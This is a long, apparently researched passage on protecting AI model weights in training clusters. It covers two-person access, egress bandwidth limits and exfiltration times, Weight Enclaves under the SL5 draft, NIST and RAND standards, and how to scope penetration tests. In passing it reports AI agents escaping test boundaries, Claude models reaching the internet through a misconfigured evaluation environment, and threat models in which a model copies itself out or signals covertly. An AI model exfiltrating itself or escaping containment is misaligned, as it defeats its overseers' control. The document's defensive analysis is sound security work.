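Human access can require a second person's approval. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The SL5 draft goes further by suggesting that a cryptographic secret be split between people, so that no one could unlock the weights alone, even by tampering with the approval software.

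Requiring two people to approve every action of a training job is impractical. A 30-day run that saves its state every hour writes 720 checkpoints, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests. It makes more sense for them to approve the job once, along with a hash of its code and the only folder it may write to. Any change to the code or the folder would then need a new approval.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. The two-person rule makes theft harder for sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects the weights from them.

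*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing provider. It concludes that Anthropic is probably not secure against corporate spies at the companies that host its weights, and so is probably breaking its own safety policy. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, left a note on the post, but the author was unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic's 2025 report does require outside partners to have equivalent controls, including approval before access and protection against insiders. The general argument still seems right, because a developer can require these controls by contract but usually cannot watch a provider's staff apply them.

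Logs should record every release of a key, every read of a checkpoint, and who approved each one. They can show that a job read a checkpoint, but not what the program did with the weights in memory. An operator can partly make up for this with a decoy, a fake checkpoint that no job has any reason to open, and treat any attempt to read it as a probable intrusion. Anthropic reports using deception technology of this general kind but doesn't describe its decoys.

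### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Egress is data leaving a protected environment. The basic control is to apply the default-deny rule described earlier for Kubernetes to every connection out of the cluster. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports that, in an analysis of 70 breaches, default-deny egress, hardware-backed login and a ban on unapproved programs could together have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65 per cent. That figure depends on one author's judgement of what would have happened.

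Some connections have to stay open, and an intruder may be able to use one of them. Model weights are unusually large, which helps the defender. A limit on how much data can leave per second can make stealing a large model very slow, though it hardly affects someone stealing a password.

A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Sending the whole model out of the cluster takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The table also shows the same model with its weights reduced from 16 bits to 4.

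| Total outbound limit | 16-bit weights (2 TB) | 4-bit weights (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

The limit also gives defenders time to respond. If they need ten minutes to notice and stop a theft, the thief gets 75 GB at 1 gigabit per second, nearly 4 per cent of the model, but only 75 MB at 1 megabit per second. If the alarm goes off at midnight and nobody looks until 8 a.m., the thief will already have the whole model over the faster connection.

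### Ways around the limit

A thief inside a training cluster has plenty of computing power to compress a model before copying it out. Storing each weight in 4 bits makes the model somewhat less accurate but often leaves it very useful. An operator should therefore base the outbound data limit on the size of the smallest version worth stealing, not the size of the stored file.

The limit on outbound traffic has to apply to the cluster's total, not just to each machine. If each of 1,000 hosts may send 1 megabit per second, the cluster can send 1 gigabit per second, and the theft takes 4.4 hours again. The total has to include every exit, including backup links, monitoring services, remote login and the provider's management network. Operators can easily overlook one, particularly if another company runs it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude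 models reached the internet during security tests because a third party had misconfigured its evaluation environment. The incident shows how a boundary can fail outside the developer's own systems, although it was not a theft of weights.

**Partial theft.** Half of a conventional model is of little use, because each layer depends on the output of the one before. A theft interrupted on day 100 of 185 would leave the thief with 54 per cent of the weights and no working model. But the thief could return later for the rest, so the operator has to track the total data leaving over months, not only the rate per second. Stealing part of a model can also be enough if the developer built it by adding a small set of weights to a public model, because the thief needs only the additions. Even at 1 megabit per second, a 2 GB set would take 4.4 hours to copy out.

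The limit on outbound data gives no useful protection to research ideas, training code or encryption keys, because they are smaller still. RAND notes that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture and leave with it.

**Physical removal.** Someone can carry a 2 TB drive out in a pocket, bypassing any network limit. Operators need disk encryption, an inventory of drives, supervised destruction of old drives and searches at the exit. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and an escort for everyone without the highest clearance.

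A bandwidth limit works best against a remote intruder who wants all of a very large model. This case is important because a remote attacker takes less personal risk than someone carrying a drive past a guard. The operator needs different controls for other cases.

### Weight Enclaves and training across several sites

Thiergart and colleagues build much of their SL5 design around this limit. The most valuable models stay inside Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and researchers cannot type commands there. Hardware at the boundary limits outgoing traffic, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot raise the limit.

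Researchers can work more freely in the wider network, where unreviewed experiments run in confined environments without direct access to the protected weights. This matters because in the draft's main example, a company's AI models do most of its research. Those models would run inside the enclave and write far more code than people could review, and the experiments they design would run outside the enclave.

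The arrangement depends on a model being much larger than the output it needs to send out, and that margin could become narrow. At four bytes per token (a word or part of one), one megabit per second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens of plain text per second. If 10,000 AI agents each produced 50 tokens per second, they would need roughly 16 megabits per second. An attacker with that much bandwidth could copy out the 2 TB model in under 12 days, or in about three days with 4-bit weights.

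The draft suggests several ways to reduce this traffic. The enclave could remove the working text that a model produces before its answer, or combine many results into one summary. A model inside could also send short research plans to less capable models outside, which would carry them out. Thiergart and colleagues give no numerical limit and list the right threshold as an open question. They say that organisations will need other controls if the size assumption fails.

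Training across several sites is harder to reconcile with the design. Each enclave must be in a single building or campus, no network may connect two enclaves directly, and any transfer above the limit must go on encrypted physical media. In the simplest form of multi-site training, however, each site has a copy of the model and the sites exchange gradients at every step. There are as many gradients as weights, so uncompressed gradients take up about as much space as the model.

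Any link that can carry full-size updates between sites can carry the whole model out just as fast, whatever the interval between updates. If the sites exchange 2 TB every ten seconds, the link must be fast enough to carry the model out in ten seconds. With one exchange a day, the link needs 185 megabits per second, which is enough to carry the model out in a day.

The sites would have to send much less than a full update to avoid this. If they exchanged updates once a day and compressed them to a hundredth of their size, they would need only about 1.9 megabits per second, and at that rate the 16-bit model would take 100 days to exfiltrate. It is uncertain whether a frontier model could learn well from such infrequent and heavily compressed updates. The draft's example, which it describes as speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which staff carry the gradients between sites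 on physical media once a day.

Thiergart and colleagues might relax the rule if long-distance links could withstand state attackers. They already require two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on links between other parts of the network, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They ask for evidence on whether even several such devices would be enough for enclaves. Better encryption would protect data on the cable, but it would not stop an intruder inside one enclave from sending the weights over a fast, legitimate link to a compromised machine at the other end.

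### What developers report

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its report describes more than 100 new security controls. At the time, 5.2 per cent of the company's employees worked in security or related roles. The protections include limits on outbound bandwidth, which Anthropic's announcement calls "preliminary". The company expected over time to reach rates "low enough that exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", which implies that it had not yet done so. It did not publish a figure for the limit.

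In February 2026, Anthropic listed a very small simulation of an isolated network among several possible research projects, and by early April it had begun work on the simulation. The plan included physical security and limited remote connections, which Anthropic's *Previous goals* calls "green lines". By May, its staff doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and the company postponed the project's first phase from May to September to work on more general security improvements.

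The October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more positive. The company has built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity is lost, though it didn't focus on matching physical security. It plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It has also begun signing all its internal token traffic, the text that passes to and from its models, and has built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This addresses the risk of someone secretly replacing a model, which a bandwidth limit cannot prevent.

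OpenAI said in July 2026 that it was introducing strict controls on how its infrastructure is configured, even though this would slow research, according to TechTarget.

These are all companies' accounts of their own work, and Anthropic's public roadmap omits details that might help attackers. Some secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders cannot use the roadmap to judge how long a theft would take. The change in tone between May and October suggests that Anthropic now regards isolation as practical for at least some inference, though the roadmap gives no date for isolated training.

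### Monitoring traffic and cutting it off

An operator has to know which transfers are normal to recognise an unusual one. On a training cluster, the usual flows include package requests, dataset downloads, measurements sent to monitoring systems, remote logins, answers from models under test, and copies of checkpoints sent to backup storage. The operator can record each flow's source, destination, and usual volume and times. Anthropic found that introducing bandwidth limits forced it to understand how data left its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

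Checkpoint copies are the hardest flow to monitor. A checkpoint includes the training state as well as the weights, so a model with 2 TB of weights might have checkpoints of 14 TB. An operator who copies one to another site every hour sends 336 TB a day. An alarm based on total volume would miss a thief who took the weights in a single day, because that would add only 0.6 per cent to the day's total. It would also miss one who took them at 1 megabit per second, which would add about 0.003 per cent a day.

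Counting copies instead of bytes helps detect theft. If each checkpoint should go to one backup server once, a second copy or a new destination is suspicious regardless of the size of the transfer. Keeping routine backups inside the boundary is better still, because it leaves so little outbound traffic that a theft would stand out. The operator can move an occasional copy to another site on encrypted drives, with two people responsible for it.

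If an intruder was already sending data out when the operator recorded the baseline, the theft can also become part of normal traffic. Researchers keep starting new kinds of jobs, which set off false alarms, so staff get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for threats from outsiders, employees and the models themselves. Such a system might connect an unusual transfer with an unusual job, but the records would also be very valuable to an intruder.

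Someone must have the authority to act immediately on an alarm that looks serious. Software can block a single connection automatically, since a mistake there usually does little harm. The security officer on duty should be able to close every outbound connection without asking the research team, whose training run may be worth millions. Isambard-AI's design includes a network kill switch for the same purpose.

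The switch that closes the cluster's outside connections should be on equipment that the cluster's own administrators cannot control, because an intruder may have their accounts. It should also leave the back-end network running. If the training data and checkpoint storage are inside the boundary, a run can continue for days with every outside connection closed, so a false alarm causes some inconvenience but no loss of computing time. Stopping the job is a separate decision, which the operator needs to make when an intruder may be altering the model. Reopening the connections is less urgent than closing them, so the operator can require two people to approve it.

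## Where published standards allow trust to remain

Published documents differ on how many of these checks an operator should apply inside a cluster. NIST's guidance for supercomputers lets the hosts running a job connect to one another freely. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to prove their identity to each other, even on a network with no outside connections.

| Document | Scope | Status | Trust inside the compute network | Outside connections |
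|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-207, Rose and colleagues | Any organisation's computer systems | Final, August 2020 | Location earns no trust, but one gateway may guard a whole data centre | Allowed, with the same checks as internal ones |
| SP 800-234, Guo and colleagues | Supercomputers, including those that train AI | Final, 4 May 2026 | Hosts in a job may connect freely after one strong login (2025 draft) | Allowed through the access zone |
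| SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson | The computing environment of AI data centres | Draft, 27 July 2026 | Zero trust recommended, without rules for particular connections | Allowed, with rate limits at some high-security sites |
| Security levels, RAND | Theft of model weights from AI developers | Research report, 2024 | Depends on the level | Normal for commercial models; isolated networks at SL5 |
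| SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues | The most valuable models and the research behind them | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Accelerators that handle protected weights authenticate each other and encrypt their links | None |

None of these documents binds a private AI company. NIST's publications are voluntary for companies, and the other two are recommendations.

### Controls that NIST relaxed for speed

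NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls. A baseline is a standard selection of these controls, and an overlay adapts that selection to one kind of system. The supercomputer overlay, SP 800-234, takes the 287 controls of the moderate baseline, adds one, and gives extra guidance on 60. The examples below come from the 2025 draft by Guo and colleagues. NIST kept the same baseline and number of adapted controls in the final version.

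One general control requires users to re-authenticate periodically. On supercomputers, operators often set the interval to infinity because a fresh login could interrupt a long job or a large download. Guo and colleagues keep normal re-authentication for administrators and suggest measures such as a screen lock to reduce the risk from other users. A screen lock protects an unattended laptop but does not stop an intruder who is already on a compute host.

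The draft similarly relaxes the requirement for a second login factor. Users need it to enter the system and again to switch to another identity, but the operator may let them move between hosts under the same identity without it.

Firewalls slow large transfers, so an operator may instead inspect a copy of the network traffic while the original continues. This inspection can raise an alarm but cannot stop the transfer in time. On a link carrying 100 gigabits per second, an alarm that takes ten seconds comes after 125 gigabytes have passed.

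The draft also allows less logging. A job running on many hosts can log the same event on each one, and the volume of logs can slow the machine. Guo and colleagues give the management zone the highest priority for logging and the compute zone the lowest. An intruder moving between compute hosts may therefore leave few traces, and RDMA transfers leave even fewer.

The draft limits this trust by allowing users to reach only the hosts the scheduler has assigned to them and by not automatically extending access from one zone to another. Within the compute zone, it counts connections between a job's authorised processes as authorised internal connections. If the operator enforces the scheduler's assignments, the trusted area is a single job, not the whole cluster, but an intruder with root on a host may be able to bypass that limit.

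### Threats and gaps in AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson wrote their AI data centre draft to prepare for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and the supply chain to separate work. Comments closed on 25 September. In late August, NIST's record of the document showed no later version.

The access zone is the part of an AI data centre that differs most from a supercomputer. On a supercomputer, it mainly serves researchers who log in. In an AI data centre, it may also answer customers' requests, fetch outside documents while a model prepares an answer, and exchange datasets with other organisations. Each of these services gives attackers another way in.

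Many of the threats in the draft would also undermine a trusted interior:

- A tenant who rents a whole machine may have enough access to alter its firmware.
- Repeatedly reading certain places in an accelerator's memory can flip bits nearby, an attack known as Rowhammer. Researchers have used it to make a model much less accurate.
- AI agents can act as insiders because they work autonomously with access that someone has given them.
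- Training across several data centres exposes internal networks to outside infrastructure, where attackers may intercept the traffic.
- Tenants, model owners and data centre operators each have something to protect from the others. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma".

The last of these threats makes a shared trusted zone particularly hard to justify, because the three parties would not agree on whom to trust. The evidence for some of the other threats NIST describes is thin. For example, the draft reports that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but gives no unit.

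Guo and Tomlinson make six groups of recommendations. Operators should strengthen the access zone and log what passes through it, monitor activity across the whole data centre, and combine zero trust with hardware security. A person should approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into production. Training should be able to continue when hardware fails, and designers should include security and ways to verify it from the start.

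The advice on hardware failures also helps with security. If a host fails partway through a training step, the remaining hosts can sometimes recompute only the lost part instead of returning to a checkpoint. An operator with such a system could remove a suspicious host without losing much work, and would be less tempted to leave it running.

Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards, and their draft leaves much of that gap open. They recommend continuous authentication for every user, device, application and workflow, but do not explain how this would work for a job that runs for weeks. They also do not specify whether accelerators should authenticate each other or whether the back-end network needs encryption.

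NIST intends to use the supercomputer overlay when it writes the later guidelines. If it copies the overlay's exceptions unchanged, the later guidelines will recommend zero trust while allowing the practices that zero trust is meant to replace. Yang Guo is the lead author of both documents, so NIST is presumably aware of the problem.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND defines five classes of attack by the skill, time and money behind them. It matches each class with a security level, which describes what a developer would need to keep its model weights from being stolen.

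| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the operation | What this means for access inside a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Individual accounts and basic permissions |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | One stolen password should not give access to the weights |
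| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Most users work through interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Controls should hold even if some hosts and administrator accounts are compromised |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights stay on isolated networks, and controls allow for compromised hardware and staff |

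RAND lists copy-resistant interfaces at SL3 and isolated networks at SL5. The other entries in the last column are inferred from the attacks each level should stop.

A broad trusted zone becomes difficult to defend at SL3. An insider may already have a valid account on the cluster, so a strong login at the edge does not keep them out. If every host inside accepts that account without further checks, the insider can look for the host with the most valuable data.

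The boundaries between the levels are approximate. RAND describes its classes as points on a continuum, and its estimates of which attackers can carry out which attacks are rounded averages of expert opinion. The 32 experts RAND interviewed sometimes disagreed significantly, and most commented on only a minority of the attack methods.

RAND's levels are also limited to theft and imitation of the weights. A cluster could meet a high level and still let an intruder change a model during training. The SL5 draft uses RAND's name for the highest level but also covers sabotage and loss of service.

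### The SL5 draft and its air gap

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, produced the draft. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from AI companies and government specialists. The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as new buildings and changes to chips.

Thiergart and colleagues design against the most capable attacker RAND describes. Their main example is a company close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more for building their successors than for serving customers. They want to protect the weights, the research, and the models' inputs and outputs. Their insider threats include a model that tries to copy itself out, although this version has no measures specific to that case.

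The SL5 Network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connections to outside networks, but it can cover several sites. An office in San Francisco, for example, could use a distant data centre over an encrypted link. Every place with access to the network needs a secure area modelled on the rooms the US government uses for secret intelligence. These areas have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and generally no windows. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden inside.

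The racks that hold the most valuable models need 100 decibels of radio shielding, which reduces the power of an escaping signal to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues worry that spies could pick up stray signals and that models might learn to send signals of their own.

Inside the air gap, each accelerator in the Weight Enclaves must still verify another accelerator's identity before exchanging data with it, and may not rely on the host to confirm either identity.

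The largest open question in the draft is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents. Companies lack a government's legal powers and records, and Thiergart and colleagues think government help may be necessary. They are also unsure how far privacy laws in California and Illinois would let a company monitor its employees.

The draft currently allows a company to certify its own buildings, but it is unclear whether that certification would be credible. Someone also has to design backup links between sites, because the encryption devices block all traffic when they fail. These questions add to the earlier doubts about poisoned data, suitable accelerators, bandwidth limits and long-distance links.

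### The argument over internal checks

The supercomputer overlay and the SL5 draft both adapt SP 800-53, so their answers can be compared control by control.

| Control | Supercomputer overlay, 2025 draft | SL5 draft, inside Weight Enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Which programs may run | Users may run their own; a list of approved programs may be impractical | Only tested and signed code |
| Encryption between machines | May not be feasible on internal connections | Required on all links between accelerators |
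| Identity of devices | General rule, under which the operator chooses the devices | Accelerators authenticate each other before exchanging data |
| Checks for altered software | System software, but not users' own programs | All code on the accelerators |

Suppose an intruder gains root on one compute host. Under the overlay, the intruder could read unencrypted traffic that reaches the host, start new programs, and use the job's existing connections to contact other hosts. Under the SL5 draft, the accelerator would refuse unsigned code and block the host from reading its protected memory. The draft's protection would be much stronger, but it relies on features that current accelerators lack.

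Supporters of a trusted zone have good practical arguments. Researchers need to run code they wrote that morning, and a failed check can stop thousands of accelerators. Watching one strong boundary is also easier than maintaining thousands of internal rules, each of which someone can get wrong.

Their opponents reply that boundaries fail because attacks through stolen accounts, harmful packages and dishonest employees start inside them. A trusted zone then lets one such attack spread. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust for this reason.

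The two documents are partly meant for different readers. The moderate baseline suits systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm, such as many university supercomputers. SL5 is for models that a state might spend a billion dollars to steal. Neither document was written for most commercial training clusters, which fall somewhere between the two.

Some internal checks also take much less time than others. Suppose each of 1,024 accelerators authenticates the other 1,023 at the start of a 24-hour job, at ten milliseconds each. Even one after another, these checks would take each accelerator about ten seconds, or 0.01 per cent of the day. On these illustrative figures, speed is a weak objection to checks that happen once per connection, though a stronger one to inspecting or encrypting every transfer.

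Checks between hosts in the same job also offer limited protection, because a compromised host that still has a valid identity can pass them and then send harmful gradients.

A sensible compromise for a commercial cluster is to make each job its own trusted zone. Hosts would authenticate when the job starts and have no route to other jobs, the management network or other projects' checkpoints. The operator could then measure how much encryption slows the actual job before deciding whether to use it. This would confine an intruder to one job, though on a frontier run that job may hold the only model worth stealing.

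### Whether an air gap contradicts zero trust

An air gap is compatible with zero trust, even though it blocks outside machines because of their location, however good their credentials are. Zero trust forbids treating location as sufficient reason to grant access, but location can still be a reason to refuse it.

Network isolation conflicts with zero trust when an operator drops an internal check because the network is isolated. The 2025 overlay draft allows this by accepting a private network as a substitute for encryption. The SL5 draft avoids the conflict for the most valuable models by requiring both an air gap and internal checks.

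Isolation makes zero trust harder to operate. A policy decision point needs current information about stolen accounts, newly discovered flaws and approved firmware, and much of it comes from outside the cluster. Isambard-AI's login, for example, depends on universities' identity services, and some attestation systems consult a service run by NVIDIA. An isolated cluster needs its own copies of such services and a safe way to bring in updates. If the updates arrive a week late, the cluster may keep trusting firmware that others have stopped accepting.

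An air gap also does little to stop an insider or a harmful file that someone carries in on a drive. Drives matter more under the SL5 draft because large transfers between enclaves have to travel on physical media.

### What isolation costs researchers

The supercomputer overlay changes little for researchers, who can still log in, run their own programs and keep sessions open for a long time. The SL5 draft would change their work considerably.

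Researchers could not write and test code interactively inside a Weight Enclave. If testing and signing each change took two hours, a researcher who needed to see each result before trying the next idea could make four attempts in an eight-hour day, compared with 96 if each took five minutes. Research into a model's internal workings would probably suffer most, because it needs the weights and often proceeds by trial and error.

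Outside the enclaves, researchers would have more freedom, but they would still have no internet connection and could not join a video call from the secure area.

The rules on physical access might be an even bigger obstacle. Every workstation on the network has to be in a secure area, and only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort. The draft reserves that level for people in charge of the weights. Read literally, the rules would require most researchers to have a cleared escort all day. A company would have to either relax the rule for ordinary workstations or clear far more people, which would undermine the purpose of a small trusted group.

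Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the lost productivity, and Anthropic has not published a figure from its own trials.

### Where AI developers stand

Most public evidence about developers' security comes from the companies themselves. RAND's third class of attack includes insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 protections of May 2025 exclude sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic was not claiming to meet all the requirements of RAND's SL3. Anthropic's isolated environments were still prototypes in October 2026. The doubts in the forum post about Anthropic's security against corporate spies are one author's personal estimate, not audit findings.

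RAND found that at least one leading AI model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. It cited reports about models from Meta and Mistral, and concluded that sufficient security would need far more investment than companies were on course to make.

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This goal suggests that none had reached it by March 2026. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft, but their involvement does not show that they endorse it or that either company has adopted it.

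That schedule may be too slow for the draft's main example. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a personal estimate that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. If he is right, the models that most need SL5 could arrive between January 2027 and January 2028, before the buildings and chips to protect them are ready.

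## Scoping a penetration test of a training cluster

An operator who has chosen a standard and built its controls still has to find out whether they work. Penetration testers can check only the parts of the cluster they have permission to attack, starting from the access the owner gives them. If the owner chooses the wrong parts or the wrong starting access, the testers may find no problems even though the cluster is easy to steal from.

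### Duties to test

Penetration testing is control CA-8 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. Each organisation decides which systems to test and how often. According to NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, testers need proven skills and measure how well a system resists attack within limits of time, resources and skill.

CA-8 has three optional additions: independent testers, red-team exercises, and attempts to get into the building. Open Security Architecture, a website that republishes the catalogue, lists independent testers as part of the high baseline, which is for systems whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm. The supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate baseline, so a centre that follows it is not automatically required to use independent testers.

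According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, independent testers have no conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the target. By that standard, the Isambard-AI team's own check using stolen identifiers was not independent. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to need most controls from existing high-security baselines, presumably including CA-8 (penetration testing), in addition to those in their draft.

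*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (NIST SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) suggests that one penetration test a year may be enough, given the cost and risk, with cheaper scans in between. The guide is much older than today's training clusters, which can gain a new tenant, new firmware and a new network within a month. A cluster's owner should therefore also test after changes like these.

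RAND asks for more at its higher security levels. At SL4, a developer should try to steal its own weights by both automated and manual means, keep looking for ways to attack the interfaces to them, and have a red team test its physical security. The testers need experience dealing with intelligence agencies. SL5 adds an active search for unreported flaws. RAND's newsletter about the study, archived by Political Emails, lists outside red-team exercises among the steps companies can take right away.

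The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code first names the attackers it intends to withstand. It then protects its models and physical infrastructure against them, with zero trust among the listed measures. To check the result, the company commits to:

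- frequent red-teaming of network and physical access;
- regular independent reviews, if its own expertise is inadequate;
- rewards for outsiders who find flaws in its public-facing systems;
- periodic integrity tests of its staff.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the EU's AI Office. The report also includes any available external security reviews. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

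The code does not define "frequent" or specify which networks the red team should attack, so a company could test its offices thoroughly and its training cluster hardly at all. The other documents also leave most of the scope to the owner.

### The harm and the attacker

The owner should first decide which harm to test for, because that determines what counts as a successful attack. If the harm is theft, the testers succeed when they get a stand-in file for the weights out of the cluster. If it is sabotage, they succeed when they alter a checkpoint and the next job loads it without triggering an alarm. An owner who asks only for a test of "the cluster's security" may get a long list of outdated software without learning whether either attack would work.

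RAND warns that extra protection against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. An owner who can afford only one test could focus it on the harm that is hardest to undo. For a frontier model, this is usually theft, because nobody can recall a copied file, while a developer can restore an altered model from an earlier checkpoint if someone notices the change in time.

The owner next chooses which kind of attacker the test should simulate. RAND's third class of attacker is ten professionals working for several months. If they work for three months, that is about 130 person-weeks, compared with 16 for four testers hired for four weeks. The owner can make up part of the difference by giving the testers network diagrams, source code and a working account, which real attackers might need weeks to obtain.

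Scarfone and colleagues recommend covering both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones, including malicious acts by administrators. On a training cluster, these can be very different. The most common intruder is probably someone looking for free computing time, but a test designed around that person could skip the checkpoints.

### Four starting points

SP 800-115 distinguishes outsider tests from insider tests. Outsiders start with a list of addresses and whatever they can find in public. Insiders start with some access and the information a person in that position would normally have. When an owner wants both, the outsider test usually comes first, presumably because testers cannot forget what they learned inside.

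For a training cluster, it helps to divide the insider tests further:

| Starting point | What the testers receive | What they can examine | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet | A list of the cluster's public addresses | Jump hosts, exposed job interfaces, remote login | Everything behind the edge, if the edge holds |
| A stolen researcher account | A valid certificate and an ordinary user's permissions | Access to other projects, the management network and the weights | How easily someone could steal the account |
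| A hostile job | The right to run any program on a few hosts | Separation between jobs and tenants, the back-end network, outgoing traffic | Weak logins and poor code review |
| A supplier's or administrator's access | A maintenance account, or a host with altered firmware | Two-person approval, attestation, resets between tenants | Simpler attacks that need less access |

Starting the test from a hostile job often gives the most coverage for the effort, because a poisoned package, a hijacked AI agent and a malicious customer all act through a program running on a host. Starting with supplier or administrator access tests the most serious failures but needs the most supervision, since a mistake with a powerful account can damage the whole cluster.

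The last three starting points are assumed-breach tests. They suit zero trust because the claims that distinguish it from a perimeter defense are about internal controls, which an outsider test may never reach. If testers had a one-in-four chance of getting past the edge in the time available, three out of four outsider tests would end before anyone had tried an internal control, and the owner would usually have paid for a test that left those claims unexamined.

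An assumed breach also lets testers check whether one control depends on another. RAND recommends four independent security layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers can start behind each layer in turn and see whether anything they find there, such as a shared password, helps them get through the next. If it does, the layers are not independent, and an attacker has fewer independent layers to defeat than the design calls for.

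The usual objection to giving testers an account is that a real attacker would have to obtain one first. This is a reasonable point about likelihood, since the test shows what an attacker could do with a stolen account but not how hard it is to steal one. Each finding should therefore state the access it started from. A few days of testing from the internet, reported separately, can assess how hard that access is to gain.

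The owner also has to choose the account carefully, because a new one made for the test may have fewer permissions than any real account. Researchers tend to collect permissions as they move between projects, so it is more realistic to copy the permissions of someone who has been there for several years.

### Permission from every owner

In many countries, breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime, and a client can give permission only for systems it controls. Scarfone and colleagues advise that if part of the target is on someone else's network, that network's owner usually has to consent in writing. The same applies to a machine that several organisations share. Testers should also check that the public addresses on their list belong to the client, because one wrong digit could direct an attack at someone else's system.

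The table shows a common division of a rented cluster, though contracts differ.

| Layer | Usual owner | Can the customer authorise a test alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Research code, user accounts, containers | AI developer | Yes |
| Operating system on a rented machine | AI developer, during the rental | Usually, within the provider's rules |
| Hypervisor, control plane, DPUs, management controllers, switches, shared storage | Cloud provider | No |
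| Doors, cameras, power and cooling | Data-centre operator | No |
| Firmware signing and attestation services | Hardware supplier | No |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish rules for customers who want to test their own systems in those companies' clouds. Broadly, customers may attack their own virtual machines and applications, but not the shared platform or anything that could affect other customers. These rules change, so the testers should attach the current version to the contract. A smaller GPU provider may have no published policy, in which case the customer should get explicit permission before testing.

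A customer usually cannot test the layers that separate it from other tenants, even though those layers matter most if one of those tenants is hostile. It can ask for the results of the provider's own tests, but staff who run the platform do not meet NIST's definition of independent. A better arrangement is a joint test, in which the provider authorises an outside team to attack its layers from tenants created for the test. The customer should ask for this right before it signs the rental contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

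Other tenants do not have to consent if the testers stay off their systems, though the provider may owe them notice if shared switches are in scope. A hardware supplier's consent matters when testers want to attack a service it runs. It is less clear whether testers need the supplier's consent to alter firmware on an accelerator the buyer owns, because doing so may breach a licence or void the warranty.

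Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in any intrusive test, partly to settle who pays for damage. They also suggest a one- or two-page letter of authorisation that testers can show to staff. Testers who try to enter a data centre at night will need this letter and the phone number of someone available at that hour.

### Permitted methods and stop conditions

The rules of engagement authorise acts that the owner's policies normally forbid. They should also state precisely what remains forbidden. "Do not disrupt training" is too vague, because testers may not know what disrupts it. For example, a tester's script could saturate the scheduler with queries, as AI agents did on Isambard-AI. A limit such as "No more than one scheduler query a second" is much clearer.

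InfiniBand needs similar care, because devices may stop enforcing their management keys if the subnet manager does not respond. A test that overloads the manager could disable the protection being tested and leave real tenants exposed.

If the testers use AI agents, those agents need a network boundary that the cluster's owner has already tested, and a person who can cut them off. Written rules are not enough, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

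Testers also need to know when to stop. SP 800-115 includes a template for rules of engagement, with criteria for halting, a contact list and a procedure for restarting. If something goes wrong, or someone finds a real intruder, it recommends stopping the test at least on the affected systems while the organisation responds. On a training cluster it may be hard to tell which systems are affected, since thousands of hosts share a network and a scheduler. Stopping the whole test is simpler, and the only loss is the testers' time.

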